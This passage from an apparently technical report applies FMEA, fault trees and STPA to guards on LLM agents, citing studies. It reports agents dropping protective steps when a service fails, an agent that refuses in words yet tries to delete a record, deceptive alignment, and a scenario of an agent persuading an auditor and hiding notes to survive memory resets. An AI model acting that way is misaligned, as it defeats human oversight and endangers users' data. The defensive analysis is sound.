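A time-out is mostly a nuisance if the harness holds the call, but a serious hazard if it does not. The analyst therefore needs to know how the harness is configured before scoring the time-out row. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give some support for the rule in the last row in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. They advise retesting any agent that has received a software update, and a judge can change in the same way.

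### Why the guard should fail closed

Outside enforcement might be unnecessary if a capable agent noticed when a check failed and stopped. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They gave seven models written procedures that called for a protective step before a risky one: backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. Then they made the protective service fail. Nothing outside the agent enforced the procedure at this stage.

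In 41 of 249 runs with a fault aimed at the protective service, the agent met the failure and went on to do the risky step without protection. It did the same in 9 of 247 runs with faults at random points. Of these 50 runs, 39 still completed the task, so staff who looked only at finished work would have counted them as successes. Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs with no fault, which suggests that a written procedure is a weak safeguard even when nothing fails. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the start in 25 of 36.

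Clearer error messages did not reliably help. In another experiment with four of the models, the researchers gave some agents a signed record of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent carried on even after the verification tool correctly reported that the protection was not in place. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times.

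Ma and colleagues tested a gate between an agent and its risky operations in an 864-run experiment. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the one-third of runs that had no gate. As they acknowledge, a correctly built gate should produce this result. The gate covers only operations that have to pass through it.

They also tested stale permission, using scripted calls instead of a live agent. In 112 cases, the authority for an operation had expired, changed or been withdrawn since the plan was approved, or the authorisation service was unavailable. One version of the gate relied on the earlier approval and let all 112 operations through, while another checked again at execution and rejected them all.

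A guard should therefore allow a sensitive call only when it has current, positive evidence that the call's check succeeded. An error, a time-out, an "unknown" and an expired approval should all count as refusals. This rule also limits what an attacker can gain. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who shares a scanning service's quota with the agent could use up the quota and make the scan fail. That would get an unscanned upload past a guard that fails open, but would only delay the work if the guard fails closed.

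A guard that fails closed still holds up the agent's work. When the protective service failed and the gate only blocked actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When the gate also explained which condition was missing and pointed to permitted alternatives, it finished 21 of 33, although that gain is statistically uncertain. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, a more statistically certain gain. An operator has a reason to switch a guard to failing open if it blocks the agent without offering an alternative, so the refusal message deserves some design effort.

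### Longer lists of failures

The two tables above are short and come from one imagined system. Several published lists can help an analyst find missing rows, but none is an FMEA that an operator could adopt unchanged.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* comes closest to an FMEA of an agent's tools and guard. Its "AI-FMEA" lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls, across four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to roll back. The signals include attempted destructive calls and access to credentials. The controls include an independent action gate, but the table has no row for the failure of that gate. It also has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so it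 can serve as a checklist but doesn't show which failures to address first.

A row on memory would be a useful addition to the tools table. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may store a false or malicious instruction and act on it weeks later, when the call itself looks ordinary. Microsoft singled out this failure in a 2025 taxonomy, which it called a "first iteration". Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, started from failures it had found in agents, had other groups in the company vet the list, and then interviewed outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that matter more once a model can act. To counter poisoned memory, Microsoft suggests having something outside the agent validate every update, limiting which components can reach the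 memory, and controlling the format of what is stored.

Reid and colleagues deal with several agents working together inside one organisation. They list six failure modes:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's error becomes the next agent's input.
- Communication failures: agents lose or misinterpret information as they pass it on.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on the same model fail on the same inputs.
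- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's mistakes.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what the others know or will do.
- Mixed motives: each agent meets its own target at the organisation's expense.

One of their examples shows why a table that treats each call separately is not enough. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. Every call after the first has the right target and arguments that match its input, so a guard that compares each call with its instructions would pass them all. To catch the error, a rule needs an outside reference such as last year's order, and could send any order several times larger to a person.

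Reid and colleagues leave severity out because it depends on the deployment. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include it in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, but their ratings suggest that it does depend on the deployment. They state that they rated their twelve example failures by judgement, and every rating is either "critical" or "high". An agent that deletes active files because their names match "old" is rated "high", while one that sends spam to get more email replies is rated "critical". At a company without backups, the order would surely be reversed. An operator can reuse rows from these lists but has to supply the scores.

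### Two failures with the same RPN

Once the table has more rows than the engineers have time for, they need an order of priority. The traditional one, the risk priority number, can put very different failures level. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives a pair of scores that shows the problem. Here they are attached to two failures of a guard:

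| Failure | S | O | D | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge times out, the harness lets a deletion through, and an alarm sounds at once | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| The log cuts off the judge's reasons, and nobody reads them | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

In the RPN, easy detection can fully offset high severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions whether a hazard is less severe because someone can detect it. An alarm that sounds after a deletion is of little use, so a sensible convention for the guard's table is to give a low detection score only if the failure would be detected before the call runs.

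The deeper flaw is in the multiplication. Severity, occurrence and detection scores are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Some scales do attach percentages to the ranks, and these show how far the product can mislead. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, print one that radiotherapy departments use. On that scale, two failures of equal severity might score as follows:

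- Occurrence 4 (0.1%) and detection 2 (0.2% go unnoticed): product 8, chance of an unnoticed failure 2 in a million.
- Occurrence 1 (0.01%) and detection 8 (15% go unnoticed): product 8, chance of an unnoticed failure 15 in a million.

The RPNs are identical, but the second failure is more than seven times as likely to slip through. RPNs are also unevenly spaced. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out that only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and none between 901 and 999. Raising a single score by one rank can move the RPN from 1 to 2 or from 900 to 1,000.

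Emert and colleagues accept most of these criticisms, including the poor agreement between assessors, yet still use the RPN. For each of three ways of checking a proton-therapy treatment plan, they compare the total RPN over 44 failure modes with the total when no such checks are done. Checks based on the machine's log files lower the total by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7% and an independent calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues do not present these figures as changes in real risk. An operator could compare two guard designs in the same limited way, with the same people scoring both, but could not defend a rule such as "deploy if every RPN is below 100".

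Car makers have largely moved to a different method. In 2019, the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaces the RPN with a rating called action priority, as VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) confirms. Instead of multiplying the three scores, the analyst looks them up in a table that gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection, and reads off high, medium or low. Scores of 9, 3 and 7 give high, while 8, 1 and 5 give low. A high rating requires either an improvement or a written justification for not making one. A medium rating should have one or the other, and a low rating requires neither. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own standard, J1739, but according to Barsalou the standard still permits the RPN.

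The new tables do not necessarily reduce the number of required actions. In 10,000 simulated combinations of scores, Barsalou found no change in that number between an RPN threshold of 100 and a policy of acting on every high and medium rating. Acting only on high ratings did reduce it. The tables mainly change which rows come first, and they still depend on the scores people assign.

According to Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, human inspection cannot earn a detection score better than 6 under the handbook's rules, because the handbook rates engineered controls above worker vigilance. By that standard, a row whose only safeguard is a person clicking "approve" should never look well protected. Another chapter of the handbook may suit guards better than the ordinary form. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes that chapter as a supplemental FMEA for "monitoring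 and system response".

### Severity levels as a filter for findings

An operator can also use severity scores after deployment to decide which of a monitor's findings a person should look at. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried this on an agent system that checks company accounts. They took four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Findings rated catastrophic or critical go to people.

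The test used 120 synthetic bundles of invoices, bank statements and similar documents, 100 of which also came in a version with one planted error, for a total of 220 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent 10,210 of these to automatic tracking and 243 to people, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43.

The reduction is less impressive because 220 of the 243 findings that went to people came from a quirk of the simulator, which had counted stray system files as missing documents. That left only 23 others. The full method weighs severity, probability and exposure, but this experiment used severity alone, and the designers had given each monitor a suggested severity in advance. The study therefore shows that the rules can reduce the number of findings, but it hardly tests whether they pick the right ones.

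The monitors' findings followed the same pattern whether or not a bundle contained a planted error. The system had two known faults: it read every document as if it were an invoice, and its cross-checking stage received no other documents to check against. These faults produced so many findings that the planted errors made no visible difference. Boston and colleagues conclude that such faults have to be repaired before anyone can expect to detect errors in individual tasks.

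However, the triage did not give the invoice defect top priority. The defect accounted for 10,057 findings, about 46 per run, and all of them went to automatic tracking because each was only "marginal". Although a single misread document is a marginal problem, a system that misreads nearly every document is useless for its purpose, so findings with a common cause need grouping before anyone scores them.

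The same precaution applies to a guard's log. If a rule misfires on every call that contains a certain folder name, the thousands of trivial alerts it produces are one serious defect, and they may hide the few alerts that matter. The paired runs also suggest a test for a new guard, in which the operator gives it matched pairs of calls, one harmless and one dangerous, and compares the verdicts. If the verdicts do not differ, the guard's alerts carry no information about danger, however carefully someone sorts them by severity.

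## What the methods assume, and where a learned model breaks the assumptions

The fault tree and the FMEA tables for the coding agent treat a language model much as engineers treat a valve. Four assumptions come with that treatment, and all of them are reasonable for the relief valve on a water heater:

- An analyst can list its failure modes. A relief valve can stay shut, open too early or leak, and there is not much else it can do wrong.
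- It either works or fails. At the rated pressure, the valve opens or it does not.
- Its failure rate is stable. If 1 in 100 valves of this make seized over the past ten years, about 1 in 100 will probably seize over the next ten.
- Harm comes from failed parts. As long as the valve and the burner controls all work, the tank does not burst.

Language models break all four assumptions, some more badly than others. Ordinary software already fit some of them poorly, and safety engineers have argued about the implications since the 1980s.

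### The earlier dispute over software

In 1983, Nancy Leveson and Peter Harvey showed how to build fault trees for computer programs. The analyst starts from one dangerous output and works backwards through the code, statement by statement, to the conditions that would produce it. NASA's software engineering handbook, which draws on Leveson's work, gives the example of a small program with three whole numbers, B, X and Z. While B is greater than X, the program repeatedly lowers B by 1 and raises Z by 10. It can then output Z, and the hazard is an output above 100.

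If B starts above X, the loop runs B − X times and adds 10(B − X) to Z. The dangerous output is therefore possible only if, at the start,

Z + 10(B − X) > 100

With Z = 50, B = 9 and X = 3, the result is 110. After finding the condition, the engineer adds a check for it (an assertion) to the code, and the program takes corrective action whenever the condition holds.

Analysts applied the technique to about 1,200 lines of control code for the Firewheel spacecraft, which engineers had already tested extensively, and found an unforeseen environmental condition that could have led to the loss of the craft. For the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant, about 6,000 lines long, the analysis took three months of work, compared with 30 years for full functional verification. It found no errors, but the engineers added run-time checks because of it. NASA cautions that the low effort probably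 does not carry over to larger programs. The method also requires a programming language with well-defined meanings, and someone has to name the hazard before the analysis can begin.

Leveson later attacked the idea of failure behind such methods. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a failure as a part not doing what its requirements specify. Software is a design with no physical form, so it does not wear out, and in most serious accidents it did what its programmers had written. The mistake was in the requirements they had been given. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the sensors gave spurious signals, which was normal. The programmers had understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed, even though both the legs and the software had met their requirements.

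Leveson also cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors from tests of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the potentially hazardous errors came from gaps in the requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Leveson concludes that FMEA is unsuitable for safety analysis and that fault trees are inadequate "if they focus on component failure".

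That condition is less restrictive for fault trees. NASA says they can show how even a system's normal functioning leads to a hazard, and an analyst could have started a tree with "engines stop before landing" and traced it back to the leg signals. An FMEA that covered only the ways the legs or the software might violate their specifications would have left those signals out.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, keep the word "failure" but define it more widely, as a departure from specified or implicitly expected behaviour. By that definition the lander's software arguably did fail, since everybody expected it to keep the engines running until touchdown. They also defend assigning failure probabilities to software. Engineers who have examined a design thoroughly might be 95% confident that it contains no faults, and they can combine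 that confidence with test results to predict how often it will fail.

### The four assumptions applied to an agent

Learned models weaken the case on both sides of this dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that engineers can hardly reach such prior confidence in an opaque model whose behaviour comes from training. A language model runs on exact arithmetic, so an analyst could in principle trace a dangerous output backwards through it, but the result would be a condition on billions of numbers, with no B, X or Z that a person could check. Leveson's picture of software that correctly implements a flawed specification does not fit a language model well either. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure themselves.

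The list of failure modes for a valve is short because it describes what the valve does, whatever the cause. Limescale, a bent spring and a defect nobody has thought of all go in the row "stays shut". A language model outputs text, and no comparably short list covers what text can do. An agent asked to free some space on a file server might do so by deleting the wrong folder, which any analyst would list. It might also free space by compressing a database file that is in use, moving the payroll archive to a public storage site, or emailing the staff to tell them to delete their own files. The analyst can add each of these to the table after hearing of it, but can't know when the table is complete.

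It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has worked correctly. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports tests of seven models, now old ones such as GPT-4o, on four tasks. The models had tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused, calling the deletion unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code to remove the record. An evaluator who looked only at the reply would have recorded a success, even though the tool calls showed a failure.

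In another run, the agent only had to calculate an average profit. It found the right figure early, then repeated the same calculation until it reached its ten-turn limit. Four tasks are enough to show that this behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. Yu and colleagues also counted every tool call in the harmful tasks as a violation, even one that only read a file.

This is difficult partly because nobody has written the requirement. Leveson points out that without a requirement, stated or assumed, no behaviour can count as a failure. For example, the instruction "Free some space" does not specify whether the agent may delete a colleague's three-month-old draft.

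An agent's failure rate can change even when the model stays the same. If an operator adds "do not stop to ask for confirmation" to the prompt to speed up the work, the agent may propose more destructive calls. In the fault tree for lost data, a rise from one destructive proposal in 10,000 actions to one in 1,000 would shorten the expected time between losses from nine weeks to about six days.

Changing the model can matter as much, since the models Ma and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they kept a protective step. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, changing the model means re-estimating all the probabilities from new records. The same paper points out that even with a fixed model, each step in a run depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps are not a thousand independent trials.

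A judge has no fixed miss rate when an attacker chooses its inputs. Suppose an agent reads support tickets, and its judge misses 1% of the malicious instructions hidden in them. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 tickets would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of getting at least one past the judge. Touzet and colleagues, whose example is a phishing detector, warn that this kind of calculation understates the risk because attackers learn from their failures. Once a wording works, the attacker can also send it again, and the miss rate for that wording may be close to 100%. The 1% is an average over a test set, which the attacker's inputs need not resemble.

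Parts that all work as intended can still cause harm together, even without an attacker or a bad decision by the model. Suppose an agent saves storage by deleting files from the main server if they are also in the archive, and the guard allows each deletion only after confirming that the archive has a copy. Meanwhile, a scheduled job deletes anything more than five years old from the archive. The agent, the guard and the job all do what their owners asked, but the oldest files disappear from both places. An FMEA of how each of the three could fail would miss this problem because none of them has failed. A fault tree for "old files permanently lost" could find it if the analyst thinks to ask what else deletes files from the archive. STPA, which examines commands and feedback as well as broken parts, is designed for such cases.

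### A detection score for deception

Some proposed FMEA rows for AI are much harder to score than rows for a seized valve or a judge that times out. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with a row for an AI system's alignment mechanism, the training meant to make its behaviour match its developers' intentions. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share the intended goals but pursues others. The cause is training that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. They rate severity as catastrophic and occurrence as "low but non-zero". They rate detection as extremely low because deception is by definition not obvious.

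"Extremely low" is an awkward entry for detection because the usual scale gives higher scores to failures that are harder to detect. If severity is 10 and occurrence is 2, a detection score of 10 gives an RPN of 200, but a reader who took "extremely low" to mean 1 would get 20.

It is also unclear what the score would measure. A yearly test improves the relief valve's detection score because a valve behaves the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. A deceptive model, by definition, behaves well under test and differently elsewhere, so a pass tells engineers little. They also need known cases to estimate a detection rate. They could plant defects in 100 valves and count how many the inspectors find. They could also train models to conceal something, but a planted deception may be easier or harder to detect than one that arose unintentionally in training. A score that follows from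 the definition of the failure mode is not an estimate, because any failure called "deceptive" would receive it.

Touzet and colleagues use the row to justify further study of the risk, which doesn't require a number. It is easier to estimate how likely an action guard is to stop a harmful call before it runs. For example, withdrawing the agent's permission to delete backups blocks that call, whatever the model's aims.

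### Working without a complete list

Researchers who accept that the list of failures will stay incomplete draw different conclusions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026, assumes, with little separate argument, that the failures of language-model agents are open-ended and "cannot be enumerated at design time". It proposes using contracts to specify what must hold. Each safety layer assumes something about its input and guarantees something about its output, with a stated probability.

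In the paper's example of a caregiving robot, one layer holds a certified set of operating conditions. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, whatever led the model to plan the visit. It also sets which tools the robot may use and how long it may act before the next checkpoint. The people who write a list of permitted conditions decide what is on it, so it can be complete, unlike a list of failures. They can still choose the wrong conditions, and the paper treats estimating the stated probabilities as an open problem.

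The paper also finds traditional contracts too brittle for a system that works in ordinary language, because any breach of an assumption, however slight, voids the guarantee. The proposed alternative is a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the breach. This requires a measure of the distance between behaviours, and no such measure yet exists for the meaning of text. Counting changed letters would not be enough, since "Delete the old table" and "Delete the gold table" differ by one letter but can refer to different tables.

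Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, object to the probabilities as well. Conventional risk analysis multiplies the yearly frequency f of each adverse event by its consequence c and adds up the results:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

If an agent makes ten billing errors a year that cost $1,000 each, and loses a database worth $50,000 once in ten years, the average loss is $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000 a year. This sum leaves out any event that nobody has listed, however costly. Gutfraind and Bier therefore recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that work without probabilities, taken from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields. The strategies include fail-safe design, compartments that stop damage from spreading, and "checkrides", in which an experienced co-pilot evaluates a new operator.

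The catalogue also includes fault trees and FMEA as qualitative tools. Leaving out the probabilities avoids the problem of unstable rates, but an analyst still has to think of the tree's branches and the FMEA table's rows. Compartments and fail-safe designs depend much less on foresight, so they protect better against failures the analyst missed.

The evidence for the catalogue as a whole is thin. In an earlier project to reduce false statements by a question-answering system, a review found 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. That figure reflects opinion and does not measure whether false statements became rarer. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems can introduce failures of their own, as happened at Three Mile Island. They also expect probabilistic methods to become more useful as data accumulate.

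Touzet and colleagues would start quantifying sooner, using structured expert estimates that analysts revise as evidence comes in. They argue that even uncertain figures help people compare risks and see how large the uncertainty is, but they warn against giving numbers too much weight. The disagreement is mainly over what to do before good data exist. Both approaches can be useful for a guard, because an operator can withdraw a dangerous permission without estimating anything and use rough figures to decide which remaining weaknesses to work on first.

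Bloomfield and Rushby think that whether analysts can foresee a system's hazards depends on how general the system is. If it has a specific function, analysts can foresee the hazards from that function and its setting. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every use and every environment. A narrow function also removes some hazards. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to query its underlying model about how to make chemical weapons, and its designers can make it unable to send such queries.

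They suggest looking for the remaining hazards by considering how a person in a similar position might perform badly or maliciously. They believe this would have exposed the danger in Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, hostile users had it producing racist messages. An operator could similarly ask what a careless or bribed clerk could do with an agent's tools.

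### Listing effects at the tool boundary

The main reply to the claim that nobody can enumerate an agent's failures is that an analyst can list the effects of the agent's tools, if the tools are narrow, without listing the causes inside the model, as with the valve. Those causes may be open-ended, but a model that produces only text has to act through tools.

Suppose a shop's agent can make refunds through a tool that takes an order number and an amount. The arguments are typed, so the harness accepts only an order that belongs to the customer in the conversation and a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. For a customer with three orders, only 300 different calls are possible, and a program could check them all. The agent can refund the wrong order, refund the wrong amount, pay twice, pay when no refund is due, or fail to pay when one is. Those five failures, each a row in the FMEA, apply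 whether the cause is a misread message, a malicious customer or a deceptive model. The cap on the amount does the same job as the assertion in NASA's example.

A cap on each call does not limit the total, since a thousand refunds of $100 still cost $100,000. The operator also needs a rule that refunds on an order never exceed its price, and another that stops automatic refunds at, say, $2,000 a day. The shop can then lose at most $2,000 a day through automatic refunds, and calculating this maximum does not require a failure rate. The guard can allow calls within the limits and send the rest to a person.

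The list is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge of the tool. If the payment system cancels a customer's warranty whenever it makes a refund, that effect needs a row too. If the tool has a third argument, a free-text "reason" that appears on the customer's statement, the agent can write anything there, including another customer's address.

Listing calls one at a time also leaves out their combinations. An agent with ten tools can call them in 100,000 different sequences of five, even ignoring the arguments. Reading a customer file and posting to a public web page may each be harmless, but posting after reading can leak the file. A guard can block public posts once the agent has read private data, but someone has to think of this combination to write the rule.

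The reply largely fails for a general shell, because the shell's argument is a string of characters, and there are more than 10³⁹ possible strings of just 20 keyboard characters. Most are nonsense, but a file can disappear through a delete command, a command that overwrites it with nothing, a script, or a job that runs overnight. A guard also cannot always work out the effect by reading the script, because no general procedure can determine everything a program will do from its text (a consequence of Rice's theorem).

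The operator can, however, move the boundary outwards by running the shell in a sandbox. The analyst can then list what the shell can reach instead of what it might run, and the worst outcome for the files is the loss of a copy. If somebody adds a production credential to the sandbox, the list also has to include everything that credential permits.

Harm from text sent to a person is harder to contain. A messaging tool can be as narrow as the refund tool, taking only a customer number and a message, and its immediate effect is always that a message arrives, but the harm comes from what the reader does next. An agent might tell a patient that two medicines are safe together, tell a tenant that a lease has ended, or persuade the employee who approves its calls that a deletion is routine. Limits on length or format can't separate these messages from harmless ones.

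A guard would have to interpret the message and check it against the facts. In practice, that requires another learned model, and the same four assumptions are in doubt for that model too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in self-driving cars, where a guard may need AI to perceive the road before it can determine whether an action is safe. The operator could restore a short list by making the agent choose from forty approved messages, but the agent could then no longer answer questions nobody had foreseen.

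## STPA and other methods that analyse control instead of broken parts

In the archive example, the agent, the guard and the scheduled job all do what their owners asked, but the oldest files still disappear. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this one. An analyst using STPA treats safety as a matter of control and looks for cases where a person or machine gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances, or did not give one that was necessary. A broken part is only one possible cause of either failure.

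### The steps of an STPA

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into four steps, which the archive example can illustrate.

The analyst first names the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. Here the loss is that files the company needs disappear permanently. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as having no protected copy of a needed file. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint that the company must always have a protected copy. Further constraints require the system to raise an alarm and make a copy if the hazard arises, and cover how to recover after a loss.

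The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. The agent commands the main server, the guard allows or blocks the agent's calls, the scheduled job commands the archive, and staff set the rules for all three. Each controller has a process model, which represents the state of what it controls. The guard's process model contains only the fact that the archive has a copy. The diagram has no line from the job's deletion schedule to the guard.

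In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances that make it an unsafe control action. There are four possibilities:

- Not given: the job never empties the archive, which fills up and stops accepting new files.
- Given wrongly: the agent deletes a file from the main server when the archive copy is due for deletion.
- Wrong time or order: the agent deletes a file before the archive has finished copying it.
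- Wrong duration: the copying stops too soon and leaves half a file.

Duration matters only for commands that last. Carlucci and colleagues left that column empty for all seven commands they examined.

The last step is to write causal scenarios, also called loss scenarios, that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may act wrongly on correct feedback, or act on feedback that is false or late. A correct command may never arrive, or may arrive but not have the expected effect. In the archive example, the guard receives correct feedback, but its process model treats an archive copy as permanent. The analyst can then write a constraint that the guard may allow a deletion only if the archive copy has no deletion date. Better still, a single program could manage both places. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes redesign that eliminates a hazard as the method's gold standard.

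An STPA contains no probabilities. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Leveson considers them unknowable. The same paper leaves open whether STPA is as useful for AI systems as for older ones.

### A calendar agent that gives away a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to individual tool calls. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list all events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then discloses the appointment in an email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

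The analysis starts from the people affected, who are the user and the other attendees. Doshi and colleagues list what each group values and invert each value to get a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss, decide which losses deserve attention, and write requirements. Because a program cannot check a phrase like "private information", they refine each requirement into a formal specification:

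| | Privacy | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Private information leaks | Attendees hear of a change late |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | After changing an event, the agent promptly tells every other attendee |
| Specification | Event details are private to non-attendees; anything derived from them is at least as private; no email contains data private to its recipient | One email to each attendee directly follows every change |

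The privacy specification restricts where data may flow, and the notice specification restricts the order of calls. Four kinds of rule enforce them:

- Blocklist: private data must not flow into an email.
- Mustlist: after each change, the agent must send one email per attendee.
- Allowlist: the first such email to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary.
- Confirmation: the user decides whether an email may include private information.

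The mustlist targets calls that the agent omits. A guard never receives those calls, so the harness would have to hold the agent's next action until the emails had gone out.

The two specifications can conflict. Anything a language model writes may depend on everything it has read, so after the agent lists the whole calendar, a strict guard would have to treat every email as derived from private data. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy of blocking all email after the agent has listed events, but that would also block the notices the mustlist requires. They suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes. Another of their options, asking for confirmation only when a recipient is outside the company, would not have prevented this leak, because the email went to colleagues.

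To check the design, they modelled it in Alloy, a language for describing software in formal logic. The model contains the steps of a run, the tools, the messages and their labels, and defines the hazard as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every possible run up to a fixed length. It quickly found runs that leaked private data into an external email when the rules were absent, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were added. Harmless runs, such as moving an event and telling the participants, remained possible.

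This result is about the logic of the rules and assumes the labels are correct. If the calendar marked the appointment's title "public", the rules would let the title through. Doshi and colleagues would therefore require every tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. They had not yet built the engine that would intercept an agent's calls, so they report no miss rate or false alarm rate.

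### Rules from an STPA on running agents

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which compared working agents with and without rule layers on three benchmarks. One benchmark, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks for an assistant that handles electronic medical records. It came with no safety policy, so the researchers generated one. A language model wrote 50 requirements directly, and an automated STPA tool produced another 5,138 candidates. The researchers drew 4% of the candidates at random, then merged and sampled again until 38 were left.

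Of the 88 combined requirements, 57 applied to the agent's behaviour, and ordinary code could enforce 34. The researchers implemented 23 of these. Most of the other 11 needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

The agent ran on GPT-5 and had the whole policy in its prompt. Without the rule layer, it still broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of tasks, and in 62% of 50 further tasks in which the user tried to manipulate it. With the rule layer, both figures fell to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because the guard rejected exactly the calls that counted as violations. The rise in the share of tasks completed, from 59% to 67%, is more informative. Hong and colleagues suggest that the guard's error messages helped the agent find a permitted way to finish.

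The experiment shows that such rules can work without making an agent less useful, but it doesn't show how much STPA contributed. The researchers did not score the 38 requirements from STPA separately from the 50 that the model wrote without it. A harmful call that broke none of the 23 rules would also have counted as safe.

### Commands that people give

A control structure can include people and departments as well as software. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed an agent that does research inside an AI company and may be trying to steal the company's code. A weaker but trusted model monitors the agent, as does a second copy of the agent itself, and a human auditor inspects suspicious work. Four of the unsafe control actions, with a cause for each, are:

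- The security team delays a shutdown after an attempted theft, because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist.
- The surrounding software orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug leaves the memory intact and nothing checks the result.
- The auditor approves malicious work after the agent has persuaded them that it is trustworthy.
- The agent hides notes in ordinary project files, so that information survives the resets.

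An FMEA would probably list the memory bug. The delayed shutdown is harder to find with an FMEA, since the alarm, the off switch and the security team all work. Mylius worked from a published scenario and did not test a real deployment. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. To show the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

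Carlucci and colleagues did a similar analysis of a coding agent, using public documents from AI companies. One of their main findings is that a correct order to stop the agent can come too late because approval takes time or the alert sits in a queue. In their scenario, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, too late to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. They also list a withdrawn permission that remains usable through a cached credential, a problem that a guard's designers could easily overlook.

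They set aside fault trees and FMEA, arguing that both trace harm to the failure of individual parts. This objection, like Leveson's similar one, is more accurate for FMEA than for fault trees.

### HAZOP guide words and SOTIF

Another method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. The analyst considers deviations from the intended process instead of failure modes, as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes forming these deviations by combining a guide word, such as "no" or "more", with an attribute of the process, such as pressure.

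The arguments of a tool call can serve as the attributes. Suppose an agent calls a tool that deletes orders from a named table if they meet a condition on their date:

| Guide word | Deviation | Guard rule |
|---|---|---|
| No | No condition, so every order matches | Block the call |
| More | The cutoff is a year too late | Send the call to a person above a set number of rows |
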